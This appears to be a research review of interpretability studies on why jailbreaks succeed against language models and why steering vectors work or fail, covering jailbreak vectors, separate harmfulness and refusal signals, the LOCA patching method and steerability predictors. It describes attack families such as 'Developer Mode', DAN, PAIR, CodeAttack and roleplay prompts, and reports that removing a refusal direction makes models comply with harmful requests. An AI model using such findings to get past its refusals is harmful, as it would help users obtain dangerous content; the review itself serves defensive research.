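Kirch and colleagues also argue that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, since the MLP defense outperformed the linear one. Their other results give this little support. The linear probe predicted success on known methods at least as well as the MLP probe in all five models. The MLP defense's advantage also depended on how the team built the probes. When they trained the probes on a single middle layer instead of the average of all layers, the linear defense reduced compliance to 13.2%, compared with 16.2% for the MLP defense.

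### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that different types of jailbreak work through a common mechanism. They tested 26 types on 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it).

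Each jailbreak vector was an average over 282 requests, computed from activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. Within each of the four models most susceptible to jailbreaks, the vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across the models. These vectors were much less similar to two control vectors, one from an unsuccessful jailbreak that translated requests into Italian and one representing happiness.

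The researchers then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn while the model responded. If the types had nothing in common, subtracting one type's vector should have little effect on another type. They also tested random vectors of the same size, because any large disturbance might disrupt a jailbreak.

The researchers suspected that the jailbreaks all worked by making the request appear less harmful to the model. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites, removed that direction from the jailbreak vectors, and repeated the experiment. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all vectors and types.

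| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Random vectors stopped about a third or more of the jailbreaks, so the control was necessary. The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of them, including jailbreaks of other types. Removing the harmfulness direction made the jailbreak vectors much less effective on the first three models, though still more effective than random vectors. On MPT, removing it made almost no difference, so the vectors there must share something else.

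Ball and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal directly and found that, in most models, successful jailbreaks reduced it at the end of the instruction. But the types of jailbreak that reduced it most were not the most successful. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest reductions and succeeded 30% to 63% of the time. One persona method had a fairly small effect on Qwen's signal but succeeded about 96% of the time.

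Like Jain and colleagues' study of jailbreaks on artificial data, this analysis covers only successful attempts. The signal might fall just as far when a jailbreak fails. The position of the measurement is also a problem, because activations at the end of an instruction partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A low score there could result from the decision to comply. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction and reached similar conclusions, although the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT.

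The steering experiment has a related weakness. In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one made the request appear more harmful. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector could therefore stop an attack that had worked in a completely different way. An intervention that stops many types of jailbreak is useful to defenders, but its success doesn't establish that those types have a common cause.

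Steering also lowered MMLU scores, by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 on three Llama models and by 16 on Qwen. Among the four most susceptible models, it stopped the largest share of jailbreaks on Qwen, but also lowered MMLU the most there.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies measured different things, and their data are compatible. A jailbreak vector is the average difference between prompts with and without a jailbreak, whether or not the attempts worked. The probes were trained to separate successful attempts from failed ones. If every jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal by a similar amount, the vectors would resemble each other, but the signal would not help a probe predict which attempts succeed.

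Many jailbreaks may make a request appear less harmful, while other factors, possibly specific to each method, determine whether that is enough for the jailbreak to work. This explanation fits Ball and colleagues' finding that larger reductions in apparent harmfulness did not correspond to higher success rates.

The conclusions conflict more than the data do. Kirch and colleagues describe the features that different attacks exploit as distinct and non-overlapping, but poor transfer between methods is not enough to show this. For the reasons above, the steering experiment also cannot show that all effective jailbreaks share a mechanism.

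The studies are harder to compare because they used different models and attacks. Only Llama 3.2 3B appears in both, with intermediate results in each. After subtracting jailbreak vectors, 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, the highest share among the seven models but far below the 57% for random vectors. The probes' accuracy on held-out methods was 55% to 64%, somewhat above chance. The steering result comes from only 50 jailbreaks of three types.

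Ball and colleagues also left out two common encodings, Base64 and ROT13, which the other study included. This probably explains little of the disagreement, because encoded requests seldom succeeded in that study and the held-out tests used the most successful methods. But encoded attacks may well work differently from the rest. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. This result concerns transfer between models rather than between methods, but it makes it plausible that only some families of attack share a mechanism.

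A more direct test would combine the two designs. For each method, researchers could subtract the average activation of failed attempts from that of successful ones, then check whether the resulting vector stops jailbreaks that use other methods. Because both averages would come from the same method, the vector could not just represent that method. Ministral would be a practical model to start with because the median method succeeded on 26% of the 300 requests, or about 78. A positive result would still need confirmation on a model with stronger safety training, where successful attempts are much harder to collect.

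## One successful jailbreak compared with its refused original

Averages over many jailbreaks can hide differences between them. One jailbreak might make a request look harmless, while another might leave it looking harmful but weaken refusal in some other way. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja therefore compare a single refused request with a single jailbreak that got the model to answer it. Their method, LOCA, searches for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak prompt that make the model refuse again. They offer those changes as an explanation of why that jailbreak worked.

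### How LOCA finds the changes

LOCA uses activation patching to copy parts of the activations from the model's run on the refused request into its run on the jailbreak. Researchers usually patch between prompts with the same structure, so that each token has an obvious counterpart, but a jailbreak can be hundreds of tokens longer than the original request.

To compare prompts of different lengths, LOCA divides each into three parts. The system tokens come first and have the same activations in both runs, so LOCA ignores them. The template tokens come last and mark the start of the model's reply. They are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one. The user's instruction comes in between. LOCA repeats or skips some of the original instruction's activations to match the jailbreak's length.

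LOCA also needs a measure of how far the model is from refusing. Generating a full response after every patch would be slow, so it uses only the prediction for the first token of the response:

L = KL(p_o ‖ p_j),

where *p_o* is the model's probability distribution for that token after the original request and *p_j* is the distribution after the jailbreak. Reducing *L* brings the start of the response closer to the start of the refusal.

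Each possible patch combines one token with one concept, which is a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. One of the jailbreaks in the paper has about 670 tokens, and the autoencoder for that model has more than 125,000 concepts, so there are over 80 million possible patches. LOCA estimates the effect of each one instead of trying them all:

score = (∇L · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v).

Here *h_j* is the jailbreak's activation at the token, *h_o* is the matching activation from the original request, and *v* is a unit vector in the concept's direction. ∇L is the gradient of *L* with respect to *h_j*. The first factor is the rate at which *L* changes along the concept's direction, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. If *L* falls by 2 for each unit of movement and the patch would move the activation by 0.5, the predicted change is −1.

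LOCA chooses the patch with the most negative score and applies it:

h_j′ = h_j + ((h_o − h_j) · v) v.

The patch sets the jailbreak's activation along that one direction to the original's value and leaves the rest unchanged. LOCA then reruns the model and recalculates every score, because one patch can change the effects of others. It repeats this for up to 20 patches, all in the same layer.

The score assumes that *L* changes at a constant rate, which is only approximately true. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested.

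### How many patches restored refusal

The prompts came from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. Kumar and Ahuja kept the pairs in which the HarmBench judge rated the plain request a failure and the jailbreak a success. They counted refusal as restored when the model's most likely first token matched the first token of its original refusal.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Average patches needed | Where in the model |
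|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 | 9 | Layer 36 onward |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | 12 | By layer 10 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 222 | 10 | By layer 22 |

Computing limits reduced the Gemma-3 sample to 140 pairs, although the caption of the main results figure gives 50. An attempt that never restored refusal counted as 20 patches, so an average that includes failed attempts can understate how hard it was to restore refusal.

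Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods for finding autoencoder features that influence refusal, one from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) and the other from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). Both earlier methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. But neither was designed to explain individual jailbreaks, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them.

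An ablation on Gemma-2 helps explain LOCA's advantage. The earlier methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose all their patches at once. LOCA performed worse when it did both, and also when it calculated gradients for each token but still chose all the patches at once. Recalculation makes LOCA slower, at about 7 seconds per jailbreak instead of 2.

LOCA patched different kinds of tokens in different layers. On Llama, it mostly patched instruction tokens in layer 3, showed no strong preference in layer 7 and favored template tokens in layer 15. It also patched punctuation more often in the later layers, but this is partly the same result because the researchers classified every template token as punctuation.

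Patches in later layers may reveal less about how a jailbreak works. In those layers, the template tokens' activations in the refused run may already contain the outcome of the model's earlier processing, so copying them could transfer only a decision to refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching a late component can restore a behavior without changing the earlier components that feed into it.

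### An example explanation

Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a jailbreak that had led Llama to answer a request about acquiring firearms illegally. The prompt told the model that it was in a privileged "Developer Mode" and should make up answers when it lacked knowledge. Restoring refusal took two patches in layer 11 and five in layer 3. In the table, the divergence is the value of *L* after each patch.

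| Layer | Patched token | Text that usually activates the concept | Change in concept | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Template token introducing the reply | Harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the instruction | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of the word "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Template token introducing the reply | Newsletters, cookies and log-ins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
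| 3 | Punctuation in the instruction | Chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Other punctuation in the instruction | Chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Template token ending the user's turn | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The layer 11 patches suggest that the jailbreak weakened a concept associated with harmful requests and strengthened one associated with coding, perhaps because "Developer Mode" made the prompt resemble a programming task.

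The layer 3 patches are much harder to interpret. The researchers take the first as evidence that the model treated fabricating the information as harmless, but they report no clear pattern in the text that activates the concept. The last patch strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, yet the model then refused, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably misinterpreted it. The last patch may also look more important than it was, since the divergence had already fallen from 4.03 to 0.77 over the previous three patches. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a yes-or-no measure can attribute the whole effect to whichever change crosses the threshold.

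### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Even the layer 11 account is ambiguous, because a concept that is active just before the reply to a harmful request could represent either the harm or the coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models have distinct signals for the two.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the end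 of the template whether the model will refuse it. This fits what Cao and colleagues found in fine-tuned models.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

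The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the directions do different things. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm, because the direction may just make words like "No" more likely. In comments on their online post about the study, the researchers accept that the direction may produce refusal words directly without representing a decision to decline.

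Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar result for the Vicuna model. They tested one jailbreak that worked about half the time and another that nearly always worked. Under both, a direction in the activations still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. This figure measures how accurately the instructions were classified, although Kumar and Ahuja describe it as the share of successful jailbreaks in which the model recognized harm.

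Not every jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal intact. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined successful attacks of three types on Llama-3.1-8B:

- DAN, which uses a persona, kept the harmfulness signal but suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, which rewords the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both.

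Once the model began answering, both signals became strong for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack. These differences support Kumar and Ahuja's decision to explain each jailbreak separately. The PAIR result also suggests that a refusal signal before the answer does not guarantee a refusal.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did include failed jailbreaks. They placed harmful requests and matched harmless ones inside four roleplay prompts, then measured how much of the usual difference between their activations remained. In the later layers of three models, successful jailbreaks retained 75–80% of the difference at the request but only 9–14% just before the answer. When the model still refused, 26–30% remained just before the answer. For two of the models, the plain prompts had a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could have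 affected the results. The third model, Gemma, showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

### Whether a restored refusal explains the jailbreak

LOCA's patches are sufficient to restore refusal, at least by its own measure. The components they change are therefore causally relevant, but they may not be the reason the jailbreak worked, because an intervention can stop a behavior without acting on its original cause.

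LOCA has an advantage over ordinary steering because it copies values from the original run, so it can only reverse differences that exist between the two prompts. But a long jailbreak differs from a short request in many ways, so restoring a few of the original values might make up for a change elsewhere that did more to produce the harmful answer.

One check would be to patch in the other direction, copying the jailbreak's values into the refused run to see whether the model complies. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasize that neither test's result implies the other's. Chowdhury and colleagues ran both on Llama-3.1-8B. They copied the outputs of three attention heads from prompts without the roleplay scenario into prompts with it, which reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse patch raised it by only 20.5 points. For three heads linked to the prompt's closing instructions,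 the first patch reduced compliance by 29.5 points and the reverse raised it by 1.2, so the jailbreak's changes to those heads were almost never enough to produce a harmful answer.

A patch may also make the model refuse too readily. In the same study, steering meant to reverse the scenario's effect increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. LOCA could have a similar problem. When Kumar and Ahuja matched instruction tokens at random, the method worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety-related information. If so, the patches may add a general sign of harm instead of reversing what the jailbreak did at a particular token. Applying the same patches to a harmless request inside the same jailbreak would help show which is happening.

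The patched activations may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. Kumar and Ahuja chose patching over steering partly to avoid this, but each patched activation combines one component from the original request with the remainder from the jailbreak. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such combinations can fall outside the normal range even when both sources are within it. This may be harmless, or it may activate pathways that the model does not ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can activate such pathways, though they consider this less likely in the activations passed between layers, which LOCA patches.

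Copying the whole activation at the same token and layer would be a useful control. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this because patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. In one of their examples, a single trained direction changed the model's output three times as much as the whole activation did, because the rest of the activation had the opposite effect. LOCA selects its directions from a fixed dictionary instead of training them, but it too favors those with large effects. If one concept restored refusal and the whole activation did not, the result would reflect LOCA's selection more than the model's normal processing. Kumar and Ahuja do not report this control.

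The first-token measure is also a problem when the refusal and the jailbroken response begin with the same word, as they did in 10.0% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma-2 pairs. The divergence is already small, so LOCA has little to correct. In one example, the model started with a refusal and then gave a second, harmful answer, as the jailbreak had encouraged. The researchers also used the HarmBench judge to assess full responses for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods did at every layer. But they assessed these responses only after all 20 patches, so the finding that six to eight patches are enough still depends on the first token.

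LOCA also leaves out failed jailbreaks, so it can help explain why a jailbreak succeeded where the plain request failed, but not why it succeeded where other jailbreaks failed. In the firearms example, the "Developer Mode" text might activate the coding concept regardless of the request. Researchers could check this by measuring the concept when the same text accompanies requests that the model still refuses. If the concept is just as strong in those cases, it cannot by itself explain why the firearms request succeeded. Researchers should have enough failures for this check, since most of Kirch and colleagues' attempts on this model failed.

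## Steering vectors: inputs and concepts that steer and those that do not

LOCA computes a separate set of changes for each jailbreak. A steering vector is simpler because the developer computes it once and uses it on every input. The same vector may therefore help on one prompt and backfire on another. A steering method may also work well for one concept but barely affect another. Researchers have compared successes with failures across both prompts and concepts.

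### Computing and scoring a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches the behavior to steer. In a dataset on short-sightedness, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars is the matching answer. Researchers run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer appended and once with the letter of the other answer. They record the activation at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

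s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where *x* is the question, *y⁺* is the matching answer, *y⁻* is the other answer and *a* is the activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two questions gave differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). The steering vector would be (2, 0). To steer the model on a new question, researchers add λs to its activations in the same layer, where the multiplier λ sets the strength.

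They measure the effect with logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Δm = m with steering − m without steering.

For example, a model might give the short-sighted answer a logit of 1 and the patient answer a logit of 3, so that *m* is −2. If steering changes the logits to 2.5 and 3.2, *m* rises to −0.7 and Δm is +1.3. The patient answer is still more likely, but the short-sighted answer's share of the probability has risen from 12% to 33%. If steering had instead changed the logits to 1.2 and 3.9, Δm would have been −0.7, and the question would have been an anti-steerable example.

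### Inputs that move in the wrong direction

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs and introduced the idea of anti-steerability, where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using seven values of the multiplier λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured steerability as the slope of *m* against λ, which is negative for anti-steerable inputs. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had negative slopes.

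A share close to half is hard to interpret by itself, because a vector with no consistent effect would raise *m* on some inputs and lower it on others, so about half would count as anti-steerable. But in some datasets, including the one on short-sightedness, the slopes formed two separate clusters, which suggests that two groups of inputs responded differently.

These groups often differed in whether the matching answer was labeled A or B. Tan and colleagues had randomized the labels, so the letters should have canceled out of the vector. Steering still worked better when the matching answer had one letter rather than the other, and the better letter varied by dataset. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering toward "Yes" was generally easier.

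This can produce anti-steerable examples. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 1 in favor of the behavior, but also by 1.5 in favor of B over A. Δm is then +2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. If A is the matching answer on half the questions, steering fails on that half, but the average effect is still +1.

These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in many datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Anyone comparing the activations of steerable and anti-steerable inputs would need to account for the answer letter. Otherwise, any difference they find might only reflect that letter, just as a probe trained on many kinds of jailbreak may learn to recognize the attack method.

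*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of steering also depends on which answer the model already favors for a given input. The paper proposes that directions supposedly representing correctness or safety really track the probability the model assigns to each answer, so steering along them would strengthen whichever answer the model already favored. In tests on Gemma-3-4B with questions about social bias and safety, a single vector built to promote correct answers did so when the model already leaned toward the correct answer, but promoted the wrong answer when the model leaned toward the wrong one.

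If this holds more widely, a vector meant to promote safe answers would backfire on the questions where the model needs correcting. The steering result comes from one small model choosing between listed answers. Comparing the unsteered value of *m* between steerable and anti-steerable inputs in Tan and colleagues' datasets would be a simple check.

### Why some behaviors steer more reliably than others

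Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. So steerability seems to depend more on the behavior, or the questions used to represent it, than on the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with 36 of the datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others with λ = 1. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted on which datasets steering would work well.

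The first is agreement among the activation differences. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each question's difference and the steering vector, then averaged the results. For the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the vector is (2, 0) and the average similarity is 0.89. For (2, 1) and (−2, 1), the vector is (0, 1) and the average similarity is 0.45, because the first coordinates, 2 and −2, cancel out and leave a vector that represents neither question well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

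The second predictor is how well the matching and non-matching activations separate along the steering direction. The researchers projected all the activations onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| ÷ √[½(variance⁺ + variance⁻)].

If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap so much that it is hard to tell from an activation's position on the line whether it came from a matching answer. A fixed shift is then less likely to change the behavior. Datasets with a higher d′ were more steerable.

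### What the longer study changes

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, submitted in June 2025 and posted online in February 2026, examines the same datasets in more depth. Braun (2025) rules out one simple explanation for unreliable steering, that the datasets were too small. For most of them, a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500, so more questions of the same kind would hardly have changed the vectors.

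The thesis also measures how much the differences cancel. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. This is largely another way of measuring agreement, because

length of s = average of (length of each difference × its cosine similarity to s).

If the differences have similar lengths, a ratio of 2 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.5 and a ratio of 4 to about 0.25.

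Cancellation also shortens the steering vectors for datasets with low agreement. Braun used the same multiplier for every dataset, so these datasets received a smaller push, which may explain some of their weaker steering. Yu and colleagues found in their own experiments that giving vectors equal length removed much of the difference in steering strength. Shorter vectors are less likely to explain anti-steerable examples, since a smaller push should rarely reverse the effect.

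To test whether better training prompts would help, Braun compared the standard format with six others that add instructions, worked examples or both to encourage or discourage the behavior. With instructions and no appended answer, agreement rose so much that vectors from only ten pairs were nearly stable. But no format steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of test questions still moved in the wrong direction.

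Braun describes the link between agreement and steerability as a correlation and considers a causal test infeasible at present. However, the prompt experiment is a partial test, and it counts against a simple causal account because raising agreement did not make steering more reliable. The instructions may have raised agreement only by adding the same text, and therefore a similar shift, to every pair.

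Datasets that steered well with one format usually steered well with others, even though the vectors could point in very different directions. Results for individual questions were much less consistent, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. The behavior being steered seems to influence how many inputs fail, and the particular vector helps determine which ones.

Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier to find the directions that best separate the groups. Along these directions, the groups barely overlapped even in the less steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviors clearly, because Braun trained and examined the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labeled. Braun concludes that separation predicts steerability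 whichever direction it is measured along, but separation along the steering direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the directions found by one of the two kinds of classifier.

### Predicting steerability from the model's output

The predictors so far describe the examples used to build a vector. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the model's output step instead, which converts the last layer's activations into logits. Applying this step to an earlier layer reveals which token the model would predict if it stopped there, a technique known as the logit lens. Billa's method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, takes three measurements at each layer:

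- The logit-lens score is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first.
- The probe gap is how much higher this share becomes when a small nonlinear network adjusts the activation before the output step. A large gap suggests that the layer contains the answer, but in a form the output step cannot yet read.
- Perturbation sensitivity is how much a small random change to the activation alters the final logits.

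Billa uses the first two to distinguish three regimes.

| Logit-lens score | Score with the nonlinear network | Interpretation | Expected result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept | No method works |
| Low | High | The concept is present but not aligned with the output | A mean-difference vector fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | A mean-difference vector works |

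The reasoning is that the output step is approximately linear. If *h* is an activation, *d* a steering vector and *C* the output step, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering toward "Paris" should therefore work if C(d) gives "Paris" a high logit. Billa added a vector in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Steering in the middle layer, where the logit-lens score was zero, did not change the completion.

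Billa first tested the method on five families of prompts, covering arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. For each family, Billa computed a vector for one answer, added it on prompts with other answers and measured the rise in the target answer's probability. Across Gemma's 26 layers, this rise correlated with the logit-lens score at 0.72 to 0.87. Both the rise and the score tend to increase in later layers, and a pooled correlation that controlled for depth was lower, at 0.51.

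The probe gap predicted less reliably whether steering would work. Geography had the largest gap in Gemma, between a logit-lens score of 0.28 and a perfect score from the nonlinear network, but steering raised the probability of the geography target by 0.08 in one analysis and 0.24 in another.

### Different kinds of failure

Billa also grouped the failed prompts by their measurements at the layer with the highest logit-lens score. A prompt counted as failed if the model's top prediction did not match the target. The percentages are ranges across three families.

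| Type of failure | Share of failures | Measurements | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the steering direction | The model does not encode the concept for this prompt |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements resemble those of successful prompts | The correct token ranks second to fifth, so it narrowly loses |
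| Chaotic | 10–27% | High sensitivity, and an activation far from the average | The representation is unstable, and a nearby layer may work better |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Low sensitivity and little of the concept | The model does not process the prompt |

Failures of the second type, which made up as many as a third of the failures in a family, looked like successes on every measurement, so comparing profiles could not have predicted them. The interpretation of the first type is plausible but untested. A prompt may also fall into that type because the model could not answer the original question, which would be a failure of knowledge rather than of steering.

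### What matching the concepts revealed

Predicting which concepts will steer at all is harder. Across the mixed families, Billa found almost no relationship between the logit-lens score and the steering effect. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.54), which could easily be due to chance.

These families differed in more than the concept. The steering target for sequences was "November", the answer to 10 of 433 prompts. For word transformations it was "thin", the answer to 4 of 506, and for analogies it was "dark", the answer to 3 of 348. The arithmetic vector used 74 prompts with the target answer. An average over three or four prompts is noisy, so a concept with a high score could still steer badly because its sample was small. The families also differed in their wording and in the number of possible answers.

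Billa therefore wrote 25 controlled families, each with two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid". Nearly all had about 88 prompts per answer, written from consistent templates. This held sample size, format and number of answers roughly constant, so the families differed mainly in their concepts. Across up to 24 usable families, the correlation between score and steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 on each of five models.

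Matching probably explains much of the improvement, but the controlled families also covered a different range of scores. On Gemma, the mixed families scored between 0.28 and 0.71, while 13 of the 25 controlled families scored below 0.1. Concepts with scores near zero almost never steered, and including many of them raises the correlation even if the score cannot rank the others.

Billa checked this by keeping only controlled families that scored above 0.1. The correlation fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. Billa attributes the weaker results to smaller models, although Qwen-1.5B is the smallest of the five and had the highest correlation. A mixed set with the same range of scores would help show how much matching contributed.

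Some concepts do not fit the pattern. The odd-or-even concept scored 0.27 on Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. Its vector did not point toward the word "odd", which ranked below 13,000th among the tokens the vector favored. Billa names gender as another exception and says the probability rose by only 0.012 because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4. But the paper's table of controlled families lists a rise of 0.151 for gender, one of the larger effects.

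Only one controlled family, "dangerous" and "safe", directly concerns safety. Gemma's score for it was zero, and steering had almost no effect. The zero means that the logit lens never ranked the correct word first on these prompts. Gemma may still represent danger, since the score could also be zero if the model tended to finish the sentences differently.

Billa also steered refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, using 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. Subtracting the refusal direction in layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, but subtracting it in layer 0 had no effect. Across layers, the effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the direction separated harmful from benign prompts. This supports separation as a predictor of steering, as in Braun and colleagues' work, but does not test the logit-lens score.

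### Directions that detect a concept without controlling it

Steering toward a concept can fail even when the concept is separable in the model's activations. In Billa's experiments, a linear probe identified the target answer with over 93% accuracy in every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering in the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 in the best layer for steering.

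Other studies have found similar gaps. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering with directions that detected hallucinations corrected none of them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate features that affected both a probe and the model's behavior from those that affected only the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behavior, while removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often.

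Some directions may fail to steer because their probes are too weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model abandoning its answer. In three models, the directions had probe scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing either of the two weaker directions had no effect, even though the weakest still predicted the behavior better than chance. Removing the strongest reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score, and the models may differ in other ways.

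Better detection would not solve the whole problem. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found what they call inverted-steering vectors, which detect a concept very well but steer the wrong way. Activations from texts that show the concept point along such a vector, so adding it should promote the concept. Instead, adding it suppresses the concept and subtracting it increases the concept.

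The team studied attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they computed a mean-difference vector for every head that detected the concept well, then steered one head at a time at many strengths. They selected three inverted and three regular vectors on one set of questions and measured them again on another set. A wealth-seeking vector in Qwen ranked matching examples above non-matching ones 97% of the time, yet increasing its multiplier consistently reduced wealth-seeking.

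The three vectors chosen per combination show that inversion happens, but not how common it is. A separate count on Gemma covers every candidate vector for the five concepts, including those computed from whole layers.

| Where the vector was added | Candidates | Strong regular effect | Strong inverted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 52 | 42 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 9 | 0 |

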